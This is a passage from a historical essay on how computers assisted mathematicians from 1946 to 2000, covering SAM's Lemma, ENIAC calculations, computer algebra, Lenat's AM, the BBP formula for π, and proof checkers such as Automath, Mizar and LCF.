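| SAM VI | PDP-6 | The user could also tell the program which kinds of formula to prefer |

The machine did more of the reasoning with each version. Early in 1966 the team still expected to need an elaborate language in which the user and the machine would discuss complete proofs. But AUTO-LOGIC turned out to be so strong that the team had the user supervise it directly and postponed the language.

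AUTO-LOGIC kept two lists of formulas, one active and one waiting. It took a waiting formula, simplified it with the active ones, and used it to simplify them in return. This step, called reduction, also deleted any formula that became trivial. In the next step, called expansion, the program combined the formula with the others to produce new ones, which it added to the waiting list in order of likely usefulness.

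Reduction alone can get stuck because some proofs have to become more complicated before they become simpler. AUTO-LOGIC therefore had a process called digression. In the earlier group example, it replaced e in e · y = y with the longer expression x′ · x, which gave (x′ · x) · y = y. Associativity turned this into x′ · (x · y) = y, the formula that starts the automated proof. This corresponds to the one ingenious step in the paper proof. SAM found it by routinely trying such replacements and keeping only those that some other formula could then simplify.

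SAM V's user sat at a display with a light pen, a stylus that a computer can locate on its screen. The PDP-6, a large time-shared computer, served several people at once, so a user could sit and think while the program waited. The screen changed every second as formulas appeared, shrank, simplified one another and vanished. The user could halt the routine, point to a place in the list, type in a new formula or delete a distracting one, and then resume the routine. A separate program picked out the steps that had led to any chosen formula. In their 1967 report, Bennett and colleagues compared the experience to watching the thoughts of "a powerful but very different kind of mathematician".

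AUTO-LOGIC's results depended heavily on the choice and order of the starting formulas. Given too many, or the wrong ones, it proved dull results without reaching an interesting one. The user could therefore hold back an axiom until the program had worked out the consequences of the others.

### SAM's Lemma

SAM became known for a result in lattice theory. A lattice is a collection of ordered elements in which any two elements a and b have a join, a ∨ b, the smallest element above both, and a meet, a ∧ b, the largest element below both. In ordinary space, the origin (called 0), the lines and planes through it, and the whole space (called 1) form a lattice. The join of two different lines is the plane that contains them, and the meet of two different planes is the line where they cross.

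A complement of a is an element x with a ∨ x = 1 and a ∧ x = 0. An element can have many complements. In a plane, where 1 is the plane itself, any two different lines through the origin are complements of each other. All these examples are modular, which means that if p lies below q, then p ∨ (t ∧ q) = (p ∨ t) ∧ q for every t.

In a 1965 paper, the mathematician Robert Bumcrot considered two elements a and b of a modular lattice, each with exactly one complement, a′ and b′. He proved that if a ∨ b and a ∧ b also have complements, then a′ ∧ b′ is a complement of a ∨ b, and a′ ∨ b′ is a complement of a ∧ b. He left open whether a ∨ b and a ∧ b can have other complements.

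SAM's Lemma settles the question. Let r be any complement of a ∨ b, let s be any complement of a ∧ b, and define

x = r ∨ (s ∧ b) and y = r ∨ (s ∧ a).

The lemma states that x ∧ y = r. On paper the argument takes four steps:

1. Since s ∧ b lies below a ∨ b, the modular law gives (a ∨ b) ∧ x = ((a ∨ b) ∧ r) ∨ (s ∧ b). The first part is 0, because r is a complement of a ∨ b, so (a ∨ b) ∧ x = s ∧ b. In the same way, (a ∨ b) ∧ y = s ∧ a.
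2. Since a lies below a ∨ b, step 1 gives a ∧ x = a ∧ s ∧ b, which is 0 because s is a complement of a ∧ b.
3. The modular law also gives (a ∧ b) ∨ (s ∧ b) = ((a ∧ b) ∨ s) ∧ b = b. Hence a ∨ (s ∧ b) = a ∨ b, and joining r to both sides gives a ∨ x = 1. So x is a complement of a, and by the same argument y is a complement of b.
4. Since r lies below y, the modular law gives x ∧ y = r ∨ ((s ∧ b) ∧ y). By step 1, (s ∧ b) ∧ y = (s ∧ b) ∧ (s ∧ a), which is 0. So x ∧ y = r.

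If a and b each have only one complement, as Bumcrot assumed, then x must be a′ and y must be b′, so r = a′ ∧ b′. Since r could have been any complement of a ∨ b, a ∨ b has only one complement. Exchanging joins and meets throughout proves the same for a ∧ b. Bumcrot's paper already had x and y and lacked only the short equation in step 4.

A mathematician who knew SAM's inner workings well was guiding it through the elementary theory of modular lattices. He hoped to reach Bumcrot's published results and perhaps try the open problem later, but long before that seemed likely, he noticed that AUTO-LOGIC had already proved a formula from which the answer followed at once. He had earlier put a reasonable amount of effort into the problem without seeing the key steps. The report credits the theorem to "Oglesby, SAM V", after Francis Oglesby, a member of the team.

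### Which aim the lemma supports

Bumcrot posed the question. The mathematician chose the axioms and steered the search, AUTO-LOGIC produced the decisive equation, and the mathematician recognized its importance. The team then checked the proof by hand, as they always did with automatic proofs at that stage. This gave them a theorem they understood and a much more compact way to present its proof.

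The case therefore supports augmentation more than automation. Licklider had expected people to propose hypotheses and computers to test them, but here the machine produced the formula and a person judged it. The case also gives automation some support, because a program found a step that a trained mathematician had looked for and missed.

The mathematician's part at the end depended on how the team was using the program. AUTO-LOGIC could also run with the denial of a conjecture on its list, and it then stopped by itself when it reached a contradiction. If the team had given it Bumcrot's question in that form, nobody would have needed to notice the answer, although the program might not have found a proof. By 1988 the public software library Netlib (1988) was distributing the lemma as a standard test problem with the statement to prove already written out, so provers could work on it alone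 once a person had recognised that it was worth proving.

Bennett and colleagues saw no conflict between the two aims, and offered the lemma as evidence for a "man-machine approach to the automation of" mathematics. But it is only one result, obtained by someone with an insider's knowledge of the program, in a subject that suited SAM unusually well because its axioms are few and mostly equations.

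Linear algebra went much worse. Many of the conditions in the team's 36 axioms only identified a symbol as a vector or a number, and combinations of these swamped the program with trivial results. A second attempt with a more ambitious theory failed in the same way. In January 1967 Roger Haydock, another member of the team, found a way to express the theory through a single function that applies an operator to a vector and specifies the space where the result lies. This cut the axioms to 17, nearly all of them equations, and interesting results appeared almost at once. The new axioms were long and unintuitive, but their purpose was to put the mathematics into a form the program could use.

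### Bledsoe's prover and the readable goal

SAM also made demands on its reader. AUTO-LOGIC could work only with lists of alternatives, so it had to translate everything else. The statement that two sets U and V are equal if they have the same members became two formulas about an invented object F:

- F is not in U, or F is not in V, or U = V.
- F is in U, or F is in V, or U = V.

When the sets differ, F stands for something that belongs to exactly one of them. The translation is correct, but anyone who wants to guide the proof must first work out what it means. Bennett and colleagues conceded that these formulas seemed remote from the original and called the case an exception.

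Woody Bledsoe, at the University of Texas at Austin, kept the mathematics in a form that a mathematician would recognise. He had already worked with a colleague on checking the unusually formal set theory of his teacher, A. P. Morse. In 1974 Bledsoe and Peter Bruell published *A Man-Machine Theorem-Proving System*, about a prover they had used on a few theorems in general topology, the study of continuity and nearness in abstract spaces. The program broke a theorem into smaller goals, much as a person would, and displayed the current goal on a screen in its natural form. The user could let it run or give it commands. A feature called DETAIL let the user step in only where, and as far as, the proof needed it.

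A person using SAM V watched the program derive consequences and looked for valuable ones, whereas a person using Bledsoe's prover looked at a goal and decided what to do about it. The second approach is closer to how people use proof assistants now. But because Bledsoe's prover worked only on the current goal, it was less likely to produce a surprising result.

In 1975 Boyer, a former student of Bledsoe's, and Moore settled on another arrangement. Their prover ran without interruption, but the user could first have it prove intermediate lemmas, which it then applied automatically. For theorems as hard as Fermat's little theorem, which says that M^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by a prime p that does not divide M, the user had to write about as much as a graduate-level textbook would include in its proof. This was close to what Wang had originally wanted, a machine that uses a textbook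 as an outline and fills in the rest.

### Why interaction came second

Fully automatic programs came before programs that helped a person write a proof, although helping looks easier than finding a proof. Harrison and colleagues give several reasons. In the early excitement about artificial intelligence, mere proof checking may have seemed dull. It was also harder than it looked, since the user needs a language in which to explain a proof to the machine, and researchers are still trying to design good ones. On early computers, a user might also submit a job overnight and learn the next day that it had failed because of a trivial typing error. Time-sharing removed that obstacle in the 1960s. Harrison and colleagues think interest turned to programs that help a person mainly out of disappointment with the automatic provers, whose power began to level off after a run of new ideas such as unification.

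Disappointment with full automation can explain why interactive proving spread in the 1970s, but interactive proving began while full automation still looked promising. Wang and McCarthy were arguing for machines that check and complete human proofs by 1961, and the SAM project started two years before Robinson published resolution. Their choice to help the mathematician was probably unfashionable. As late as 1975, the Formal Reasoning Project began an account of its proof checker by explaining why it was doing something "as apparently dull as merely checking" proofs when computers had been generating them for years.

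## Computer calculation and experiment in mathematics, 1946 to 2000

In 1946 the American number theorists Derrick and Emma Lehmer used the electronic computer ENIAC to calculate a table about powers of 2. It calculated much faster than a person could, but it did not prove anything, and the Lehmers decided what to do with the results. Over the next half-century other mathematicians used computers in a similar way, to look at examples, test guesses and handle long formulas, and mostly supplied the proofs themselves.

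### The Lehmers on ENIAC

The table concerned a quick test for primes. If n is an odd prime, then 2ⁿ leaves remainder 2 when divided by n. The converse is false, but the smallest odd counterexample is 341 = 11 × 31. Someone who checked only smaller odd numbers would have found every case consistent with the converse.

To find such exceptions, Derrick Lehmer used the exponent of 2 for each prime p. This is the smallest positive e for which 2ᵉ leaves remainder 1 on division by p. Successive powers of 2 divided by 31 leave remainders 2, 4, 8, 16 and 1, so the exponent for 31 is 5. For 11 it is 10. In 1936 Lehmer had proved that a product of two primes p and q passes the test exactly when p − 1 is a multiple of q's exponent and q − 1 is a multiple of p's. The product of 11 and 31 passes because 10 is a multiple of 5 and 30 is a multiple of 10. The existing table of exponents stopped at 300,000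 and contained many errors.

Bullynck and De Mol (2010), in *Setting-up early computer programs*, reconstructed how the Lehmers got a better one. A person looking for e would try only the divisors of p − 1, because e is always one of them. The Lehmers instead had ENIAC use what Derrick called an "idiot" approach, starting from 2 and doubling repeatedly, subtracting p whenever the result reached p, until it got 1. This took about two seconds per prime, less time than a person needed to copy down p. Trying only the divisors would have required someone to prepare data by hand on punched cards.

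ENIAC also had to find its own primes. Fourteen of its twenty adding units simultaneously checked whether the next odd number was a multiple of 3, 5, 7 or any other prime up to 47. Some composites passed this test, so a later step rejected any number p for which e did not divide p − 1. Between one and three million, 25 composites passed both tests, and Emma Lehmer removed them by comparing the output with a list of primes.

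The Lehmers therefore chose the problem and supplied every idea, and Emma Lehmer did the final checking. They found errors in the old table and new factors of numbers of the form 2ⁿ ± 1. Most pure mathematicians had less use for such machines. Fortune (1958) still reported that computers had "as yet contributed little to pure mathematical theory".

### Lehmer's case for exploration

Derrick Lehmer had been building calculating machines since 1926, when he made one from bicycle chains that tested 60 numbers a second. His father, also a number theorist, had taught him that number theory is an experimental science. De Mol (2009), in *Doing Mathematics on the ENIAC*, quotes Lehmer's complaint that many doctoral students wrote about a class of objects without ever having seen one at close range. He thought mathematicians were developing their subject around what general methods could prove, and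 hoped computers would let them explore what actually existed in it.

Lehmer listed the uses of a computer in order of how much the computer did. It could search for a counterexample, as Alan Turing did for the Riemann hypothesis in 1950 on a computer in Manchester. If the search found none, a careful study of the cases might show why the statement was true and suggest a proof. A computer could also produce tables of the kind from which people had discovered most of the classical theorems of number theory, or prove a theorem by working through a large but finite number of cases.

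The mathematician John von Neumann, who had also used ENIAC, disagreed about tables. He said nobody could absorb that much output, because "there is a worse bottleneck at the human intellect", and he wanted a computer to return a few numbers, or a yes or no. Lehmer accepted that people could not read such long tables and proposed that the computer inspect them too, with advice from the programmer. That solves the problem of length, but the program will find only the kinds of pattern someone has told it to look for, and the user who spotted SAM's Lemma in a list of formulas had not told the program to look for it.

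The two men agreed more closely on the purpose of calculation. Von Neumann saw a vicious circle in subjects such as turbulence, where mathematicians needed intuition to find proofs but needed some successful mathematics to acquire it. He thought that solving a few critical cases numerically might break the circle.

In 1962 the Lehmers, with William Mills and John Selfridge, took the last step on Derrick's list. The cubic residues of a prime are the non-zero remainders left when cubes are divided by it. For 13 they are 1, 5, 8 and 12, with no three in a row. Their programs showed that only thirteen primes, the largest of them 283, lack three consecutive cubic residues, and that for every other prime a run of three occurs no later than 23,532, 23,533 and 23,534. The four chose the method without knowing whether the search would end, and the computer found the bound. Lehmer admitted that nobody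 knew every detail of the proof and that they could follow it only in outline, from the machine's progress reports, so they understood this result much less than the table from ENIAC.

### Ulam's experiments

In 1946 the Polish-American mathematician Stanisław Ulam was recovering from an illness and playing solitaire. He tried to calculate the chance of winning a game, then realised that it might be more practical to play a hundred games and count the wins. He and von Neumann developed this idea into the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an answer from many random trials, and used it for calculations on nuclear weapons.

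Ulam thought mathematicians could experiment in the same way. The last chapter of his 1960 book of unsolved problems presents computers as a "heuristic aid", a help in finding ideas. John Oxtoby's review, reproduced in MacTutor's *Stanisław Ulam Books*, describes Ulam's suggestion that a person watching a display could steer a machine towards a critical point better than a search program could. Ulam expected this kind of collaboration to bring the most progress in the near future.

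His best-known experiment had already shown that a calculation could surprise the people who ran it. Fermi, Pasta and Ulam (1955), in *Studies of Nonlinear Problems. I*, simulated a vibrating string as a row of up to 64 points, with forces between neighbours. If the forces are exactly proportional to the stretching, a string that starts as a single smooth wave keeps that shape for ever. The three added a small extra term to the force. They expected the energy to spread gradually into increasingly complicated shapes, called modes, and wanted to measure how fast this happened.

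At first the energy began to spread. Then the second mode grew until it held more energy than all the others together, and later the third took its place. Eventually the first mode returned to within one per cent of its original energy. The team checked that the total energy stayed constant and that the same program gave the right answer for the ordinary string after 10,000 steps. These checks made an arithmetic error an unlikely explanation.

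According to *Fermi, Pasta, Ulam and a mysterious lady* in Physics Today, the researchers saw the energy return only because someone forgot to stop the machine one day. The report names Mary Tsingou, who wrote and ran the program, among those who did the work but not as an author. The authors thank her in a footnote. They also conjectured a general theorem about such systems. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal explained the energy's return by solitons, solitary waves that pass through one another unchanged, and their work began a new area of mathematics.

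### Formulas on a screen

Ulam's idea of an operator at a display needed a computer that responded immediately. In the early 1960s the mathematician Glen Culler and the physicist Burton Fried built such a system in California. Users of their on-line system worked with whole functions. For example, one key took the sine of every value in a list, and another drew the result as a curve. Users could store a sequence of key presses under a new key, as Licklider had recommended. One early success was solving an equation from the theory of superconductivity in which the unknown function appears on both sides. The usual approach is to guess the function, calculate a better guess from it and repeat. With the curve on the screen, a physicist could see when the guesses were going wrong and change them.

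Unlike Culler and Fried's system, which worked with numbers, William Martin's Symbolic Mathematical Laboratory, the subject of a 1967 MIT thesis, worked with formulas. According to HOPL's *SML*, an entry in a catalogue of programming languages, it had a display screen and a light pen. Martin wanted the screen to show a formula as a textbook would print it, and the user to point to the part to change.

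Martin, Joel Moses and Carl Engelman then started MACSYMA, a large computer algebra system, at MIT in the late 1960s. Such a system manipulates formulas exactly, but it often cannot determine which form its user wants. For example, (x¹⁰⁰ − 1)/(x − 1) equals 1 + x + x² + … + x⁹⁹. The fraction is far shorter, but the sum can be evaluated at x = 1. Which form is simpler depends on what the user plans to do next, so MACSYMA's users had to choose the form themselves.

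### How integration became an algorithm

Integrating a formula means finding another formula whose derivative is the first. Students learn it as a collection of tricks, and James Slagle's program SAINT (1961) tried these tricks much as a good student would. Moses's program SIN (1967) relied less on searching and more on recognising which method fitted the problem. If either program failed, an answer might still exist, because a trick it had not tried might have worked.

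Robert Risch removed that doubt in 1969 for a wide class of formulas built from powers, exponentials and logarithms. His method rests on a theorem that goes back to Joseph Liouville in the nineteenth century. If the integral of such a formula can be written with the same kinds of function, it must have a particular form. A program can therefore write down that form with unknown parts and try to solve for them.

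Take the integral of e^(x²). By Liouville's theorem, if it has a formula at all, it has the formula r · e^(x²), where r is a ratio of polynomials in x. The derivative of this is (r′ + 2xr) · e^(x²), so r must satisfy

r′ + 2xr = 1.

If r had a denominator, differentiating r would raise the denominator's power, and nothing in 2xr could cancel the result. So r must be a polynomial. But then 2xr has a higher degree than both r and r′, so r′ + 2xr has degree at least 1 and cannot equal 1. The integral of e^(x²) therefore has no such formula. For x · e^(x²), the equation becomes r′ + 2xr = x, which r = ½ solves, so the integral is ½e^(x²).

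Risch's method removed the need for ingenuity in integration, and with it the practice in recognising useful substitutions. It can also prove that a function has no elementary antiderivative, which no collection of tricks could do. A user can check an antiderivative by differentiating it, but must trust both the theorem and the program when the result is that none exists. Most computer algebra systems implement only part of the method, so their failure to find an antiderivative does not always prove that none exists.

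This question of trust became more pressing as mathematicians moved to commercial systems such as Maple and Mathematica. De Mol (2021) points out in *Programmed mathematics* that mathematicians cannot inspect much of these systems' code. Hardware can also be faulty. In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely traced an inconsistency in his calculations on primes to an error in how Intel's Pentium chip divided numbers.

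### Iverson's notation

Kenneth Iverson, a Canadian mathematician, thought a computer could help people most by giving them a better language. In his 1979 Turing Award lecture, *Notation as a Tool of Thought*, he argued that mathematical notation helps people reason but is inconsistent and cannot run on a computer, and that programming languages are poor for reasoning. He meant his own language, APL, to help people reason and to run on a computer.

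In APL, ⍳5 is the list 1 2 3 4 5, the sign ⌽ reverses a list, and +/ adds up its elements. So +/⍳5 is 15. The same symbols give a proof for any n:

1. +/⍳n equals +/⌽⍳n, because the order of addition does not matter.
2. So twice the sum is +/((⍳n) + (⌽⍳n)).
3. That list consists of n copies of n + 1. For n = 5 it is 6 6 6 6 6.
4. So the sum is n(n + 1)/2.

The clear advantage of the notation is that each expression is both a step in the argument and a program, so a doubtful reader can run it with n = 1,000. Iverson's claim resembles Engelbart's hypothesis that the way people handle symbols affects what they can think. His examples illustrate the claim well but do not test it. Someone who writes 1 + 2 + … + n above the same numbers in reverse order sees the same proof without learning APL.

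### Lenat's AM

In all this work, people decided what was worth looking at. Douglas Lenat's program AM, the subject of his 1976 thesis at Stanford, was meant to decide this itself. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules for forming new concepts, looking at examples and rating how interesting the results were. It then worked on whatever had the highest rating.

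One of AM's rules was to look at the extreme cases of an operation. Once AM had the concept of a number's divisors, this rule led it to numbers with very few of them. Numbers with exactly two divisors are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes, such as 4, 9, 25 and 49. AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but it had no means of proving anything.

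Critics objected that Lenat had supplied much of the meaning. AM represented the number three as a list of three identical symbols, and people gave the concept its name. Lenat could also steer a run towards a concept he liked. Since he already knew number theory, he could recognise primes in the output and pass over the duller concepts around them. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna compared the thesis's general account of AM with its details, and argued that the program could not have worked quite as Lenat described. The same year Lenat and John Seely Brown attributed AM's success to the programming language Lisp. AM made small changes to short Lisp programs, and they argued that Lisp is so close to elementary mathematics that many such changes happen to produce something meaningful. AM made fewer discoveries as it moved away from its starting concepts.

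AM still deserves some credit despite these objections, since its rules did lead from sets to primes. But the evidence that it could select interesting results is weak, because the person judging its output knew which results were famous. SAM's Lemma, by contrast, answered an open question, and anyone could check it.

### A formula for π

A program does not have to judge what is interesting if mathematicians can specify precisely what it should look for. In 1949 ENIAC calculated about 2,000 decimal digits of π because von Neumann wanted to know whether they looked random. In 1995 a computer search found a formula for calculating a binary digit far along in π without calculating all the digits before it, which mathematicians had long assumed was impossible.

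The search used PSLQ, an algorithm that takes several numbers, calculated to many decimal places, and looks for whole-number multiples of them that add up to zero. Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe had noticed that one can calculate remote binary digits of any sum with powers of 2 in its denominators, so they wanted to write π in terms of such sums. Let Sⱼ be the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2, …, of 1/(16ᵏ(8k + j)). Four of these sums are:

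| Sum | Value |
|---|---|
| S₁ | 1.0071845 |
| S₄ | 0.2554128 |
| S₅ | 0.2050026 |
| S₆ | 0.1713171 |

The search found that 4S₁ − 2S₄ − S₅ − S₆ agrees with π to seven decimal places, 3.1415927. This is weak evidence that they are equal. There are nearly 800 billion ways to choose nine whole numbers between −10 and 10 as multipliers for π and S₁ to S₈, so some combinations will come very close to zero by luck. Agreement to a hundred places would leave no reasonable doubt, but it would not be a proof.

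The proof turned out to be easy. Each Sⱼ equals an integral, and after a change of variable the whole combination becomes the integral from 0 to 1 of

(16y − 16) / ((y² − 2)(y² − 2y + 2)).

A student who knows partial fractions can split this into two parts, which equal −2 ln 2 and 2 ln 2 + π and so add up to exactly π. De Mol notes that the discoverers said they found the formula by inspired guessing and extensive searching, not by formal reasoning. People chose the problem and guessed which sums to try, the computer found the multipliers, and people proved the result and understood every line of the proof.

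To find a binary digit far along in π, one multiplies the formula by a large power of 16 and keeps only the fractional part. This requires finding the remainder when a power of 16 is divided by 8k + j. The Lehmers' table required the same kind of arithmetic, but repeated squaring is much faster than the doubling they used. Bailey, Borwein and Plouffe used the method to calculate the ten-billionth digit of π in base 16 without calculating all the earlier ones.

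The same kind of search can catch human mistakes. A manuscript gave the value of an infinite sum with the coefficient 51/2880. When Bailey and Jonathan Borwein, Peter's brother, ran PSLQ on the sum, the search returned 151/2880, and they found that somebody had dropped a digit in copying.

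## Proof checkers and proof assistants, 1967 to 2000

In the 1960s the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn and his doctoral student W. van der Meijden were trying to prove a theorem of analysis without the axiom of choice, an assumption of set theory that de Bruijn preferred to avoid. De Bruijn found the central lemma very hard to picture. According to Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, he wrote the known facts as logical formulas at the top left of a sheet of paper of about half a square metre and the goal at the bottom right, then worked from both ends until they met. The shape of the formulas dictated almost every step, so he did not need to understand the concepts. It occurred to him that a computer could help with this kind of work.

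In 1967 de Bruijn began to design Automath, a formal language for mathematics with a program to check it. His 1991 paper *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* compares an automatic prover to a professor, who does harder work but may choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to understand whatever people present. De Bruijn wanted a checker that could handle all of mathematics. He hoped that within a decade or two mathematicians would have one on their desks, and that referees could then judge only whether a paper was interesting and new, without worrying about whether it was correct.

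### A proof as an object with a type

Automath gives every expression a type, which records what kind of thing the expression stands for. The type of 3 is "natural number". De Bruijn gave proofs types in the same way, so an expression can have the type "proof of p".

A proof of "p implies q" is then a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. To prove "p implies p", one needs a function that takes a proof of p and produces a proof of p. The function that returns its input unchanged will do:

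λh : p. h

This means "given h, a proof of p, return h". Its type is p → p, which is the statement to prove. (Automath's own version has a few more symbols, because it kept a statement separate from the type of its proofs.) A slightly longer example proves that if p implies q and q implies r, then p implies r:

λf : p → q. λg : q → r. λh : p. g(f(h))

Here f turns h into a proof of q, and g turns that into a proof of r. To check the proof, a program works out the type of the whole expression and compares it with the statement, which requires no search. If the writer had put f(g(h)) by mistake, the program would find that g needs a proof of q but h is a proof of p.

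Using a theorem likewise means applying a function. The theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd is a function. Given the number 7 and a proof that 7 is a prime greater than 2, it returns a proof that 7 is odd. The logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard had found the same correspondence between proofs and functions, and de Bruijn arrived at it largely independently.

### Landau's textbook in Automath

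To test whether Automath could handle real mathematics, L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated all of Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis* into it. Landau builds up the number system from the natural numbers to the complex numbers in unusually full detail, and in his preface he assumes only that readers can think logically and know German. Van Benthem Jutting (1979), in *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System*, remarks that Automath took the place of German, but he had to work out from Landau's text what "logical thinking" included. For instance, Landau proves one theorem by remarking that three cases exclude one another and cover every possibility. A reader sees this at a glance, but the full argument must be written out for a checker.

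The logic proved to be the easy part and took up only about 4 per cent of the stored expressions. The project finished in the autumn of 1975 with 13,433 computer-checked lines. One version of the checker took about 81 minutes to check the whole text, which filled some 500 pages. The checking program was only a few pages long, and de Bruijn argued that the result could be trusted because it is much easier to make sure that a short program is correct than to make sure of every proof it checks.

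Automath required people to supply every idea and nearly every step of a proof. Most of de Bruijn's students produced a complete checked proof of a theorem they had already met, such as the Banach–Steinhaus theorem of analysis, in about 100 hours each, including the course. They could assume earlier results as axioms, which saved a great deal of work. De Bruijn thought that explaining mathematics to a machine could improve an author's understanding, but he also saw the temptation to stop polishing a proof as soon as the machine accepted it.

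Mathematicians did not take up Automath. De Bruijn blamed their unfamiliarity with the λ notation, though the labour of writing proofs in the system was probably a bigger obstacle. Automath's influence came later, through Coq, which Gérard Huet and Thierry Coquand began in France in 1984. Coq also stores proofs as expressions with types.

### Mizar and the language of mathematicians

In November 1973 Andrzej Trybulec, a Polish topologist finishing his doctorate, proposed a language in which an author could write a paper that a computer would check. He based it on the way mathematicians write. By 1975 he was also planning a database of checked results and automatic translation of papers into natural languages, an idea he admitted bordered on science fiction. His team tested the language, called Mizar, by trying to express published papers in it.

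In Mizar the proof that p implies r looks roughly like this:

- assume A: (p implies q) & (q implies r);
- then B: p implies q;
- C: q implies r by A;
- assume p;
- then q by B;
- hence r by C;

In a Mizar proof, the author states each intermediate result and uses "by" to name the facts it follows from, while "then" and "hence" add the previous line to those facts. The checker has to find the logical step that connects them, and the first version compared each line with about 500 patterns of inference. The Automath expression g(f(h)) contains the same argument, but the Mizar text states the intermediate result q explicitly.

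A person writing a proof in Mizar therefore still plans it and can read it afterwards, while the program does the smallest steps. Harrison and colleagues report that Mizar's library, begun in 1989, had grown to about 1,200 articles by 2014. Wiedijk writes in *The Mathematical Vernacular* that the proof languages of Mizar, Hyperproof and Isabelle are all basically the same. This similarity would be stronger evidence that there is one natural way for people to write a formal proof if Isabelle's language, Isar, had not been partly modelled on Mizar.

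### Milner's protected theorems

The British computer scientist Robin Milner turned to interactive proof after writing an automatic prover in Swansea and finding how little it could do. In a 2003 interview with Martin Berger, he described himself as "more interested in amplifying human intelligence than I am in artificial intelligence". In a later interview, published in *Masterminds of Programming* (Biancuzzi and Chromatic, 2009), he described the provers of around 1970 as lying at two extremes, with some trying to generate the whole proof and others, such as Automath, only checking each small step.

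Milner built his first proof assistant, LCF, with colleagues at Stanford in 1971 and 1972. It had two serious faults. Stored proofs quickly filled the computer's memory, and users could not add their own commands. After Milner moved to Edinburgh, he and a new team designed a version that fixed both.

Edinburgh LCF came with a programming language, ML, in which users could write their own proof procedures. ML had a special data type for theorems, and only a small group of functions, the kernel, could create values of that type. Each of these functions carried out one basic rule of logic. Other programs could inspect theorems and pass them to the kernel to derive new ones.

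Suppose a user wants a command that takes the theorems "p implies q" and "q implies r" and returns "p implies r". The user can program it from simpler rules:

1. ASSUME creates the theorem "assuming p, p".
2. MP combines it with "p implies q" to give "assuming p, q".
3. MP combines this with "q implies r" to give "assuming p, r".
4. DISCH moves the assumption into the statement, giving "p implies r".

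If the user mixes up the two theorems, MP receives "q implies r" and p at step 2. MP cannot combine them, so the command fails without producing a theorem. A bug in a user's program can waste time or produce a true theorem the user didn't want, but it cannot produce a false one unless the kernel is wrong.

LCF's design made it safe to add automation. In most other systems, adding a new method of proof meant changing code that everybody had to trust. An LCF user could write a tactic that tried thousands of possibilities, using any trick that happened to work, however dubious. The user could then give the tactic a tedious part of the proof and direct the rest.

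Automation grew in LCF's descendants. Mike Gordon, at Cambridge, adapted LCF into HOL to verify hardware, and Lawrence Paulson developed Isabelle. By the 1990s Isabelle had tactics that searched for complete proofs of small logical goals. Coq added LCF-style tactics in 1989 and continued to store its proofs.

LCF saved memory by not storing proofs. Gordon compared this to a lecturer rubbing out the early steps on a blackboard to make room for more. The system kept the theorem, and the user kept the program that proved it. De Bruijn had misgivings about systems that fill a gap in a proof automatically and then discard the argument. He called them "black box systems" and thought them slightly unethical. A user who wants to understand an LCF proof can rerun the tactics one at a time and look at the goals in between, but may still learn nothing from a tactic that finishes a goal in one step.

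### Boyer and Moore's prover

Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore's prover lay between Milner's two extremes. Users guided it with lemmas, and Boyer and Moore described it as an attempt at a "high-level proof checker", but it could also find short proofs on its own.

One of these was the associativity of multiplication, (x · y) · z = x · (y · z). The program knew only that 0 · y = 0 and that (x + 1) · y = y + x · y. It chose induction on x, because the definition of multiplication works by reducing x. After simplifying the next case and using the induction hypothesis, it had to prove

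(y + x · y) · z = y · z + (x · y) · z.

The program then discarded the hypothesis and replaced x · y with a new variable w, which gave (y + w) · z = y · z + w · z. This is the distributive law, which it had not been asked to prove. The program proved it by another induction, and the whole proof took about ten seconds.

The replacement is risky, since a more general statement may be false. For harder theorems the user had to guide the program by supplying lemmas, and because it applied every proved lemma automatically, their choice and form affected its later proof attempts. Moore lists 172 lemmas for a proof that RSA encryption can be reversed, 348 for Gauss's law of quadratic reciprocity and 1,741 for Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which Natarajan Shankar proved with the system in the 1980s.

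Shankar had to understand Gödel's proof to choose the 1,741 lemmas, but unlike an Automath author, he did not have to spell out every step. Boyer and Moore's prover had no small kernel, however, so anyone who relied on its theorems had to trust a large and complicated program.

### The de Bruijn factor

A formal proof is usually longer than the ordinary one, and de Bruijn thought it important that the ratio of their lengths stay constant through a book. If it grew from chapter to chapter, nobody could formalise much mathematics. Van Benthem Jutting measured the number of stored expressions per word of Landau's German text. The ratio was not quite constant. It rose from 3.8 in the first chapter to 6.4 in the fourth, which has complicated definitions, then fell to 5.5 in the fifth.

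Wiedijk, in *The De Bruijn Factor*, proposed a standard measure, the size of the formal text divided by the size of the informal one. He compressed both computer files before comparing them, so that long names and extra spaces would count for little. De Bruijn had guessed that the factor for Automath might be 10 or 20. Wiedijk's web page *The "de Bruijn factor"* gives the values he later collected, including these:

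| Text | System | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Landau's textbook | Automath | 3.7 |
| Part of a paper on digital images | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Four pages on continuous lattices | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Three pages on infinite series | HOL | 3.7 |
| One page on the multiset order | HOL | 1.3 |
| The same page | Isabelle's Isar | 1.1 |
| A passage of topological analysis | HOL | 8.8 |
| One page of number theory | HOL | 0.44 |

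In the last case the formal text was less than half as long as the original. Most values are close to four, which Wiedijk attributes to people choosing texts that suit their system. Landau left out so little that the factor was 3.7 even in Automath, while the Mizar authors had a stronger checker but worked from terser originals.

The factor measures length, so it does not show how many hours the work took or whether anyone can read the result. Wiedijk suggested that mathematicians would start to use proof checkers for serious work when the factor fell below some threshold, which might differ between subjects. He did not specify the threshold, and he expected formal texts to always be somewhat longer than informal ones.

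### The QED Manifesto

In 1994 an anonymous group published the *QED Manifesto*, a proposal to put all important mathematical knowledge into one computer system and have a machine check every entry. The manifesto argued that the system would, among other benefits, help mathematicians navigate a growing literature, support the verification of complicated technology and improve teaching. It also presented the system as a cultural monument. Because logicians disagreed about foundations, the manifesto suggested a weak common logic, the "root logic", for recording what follows from each set of axioms. The group expected the work to need hundreds of mathematicians and the support of research agencies.

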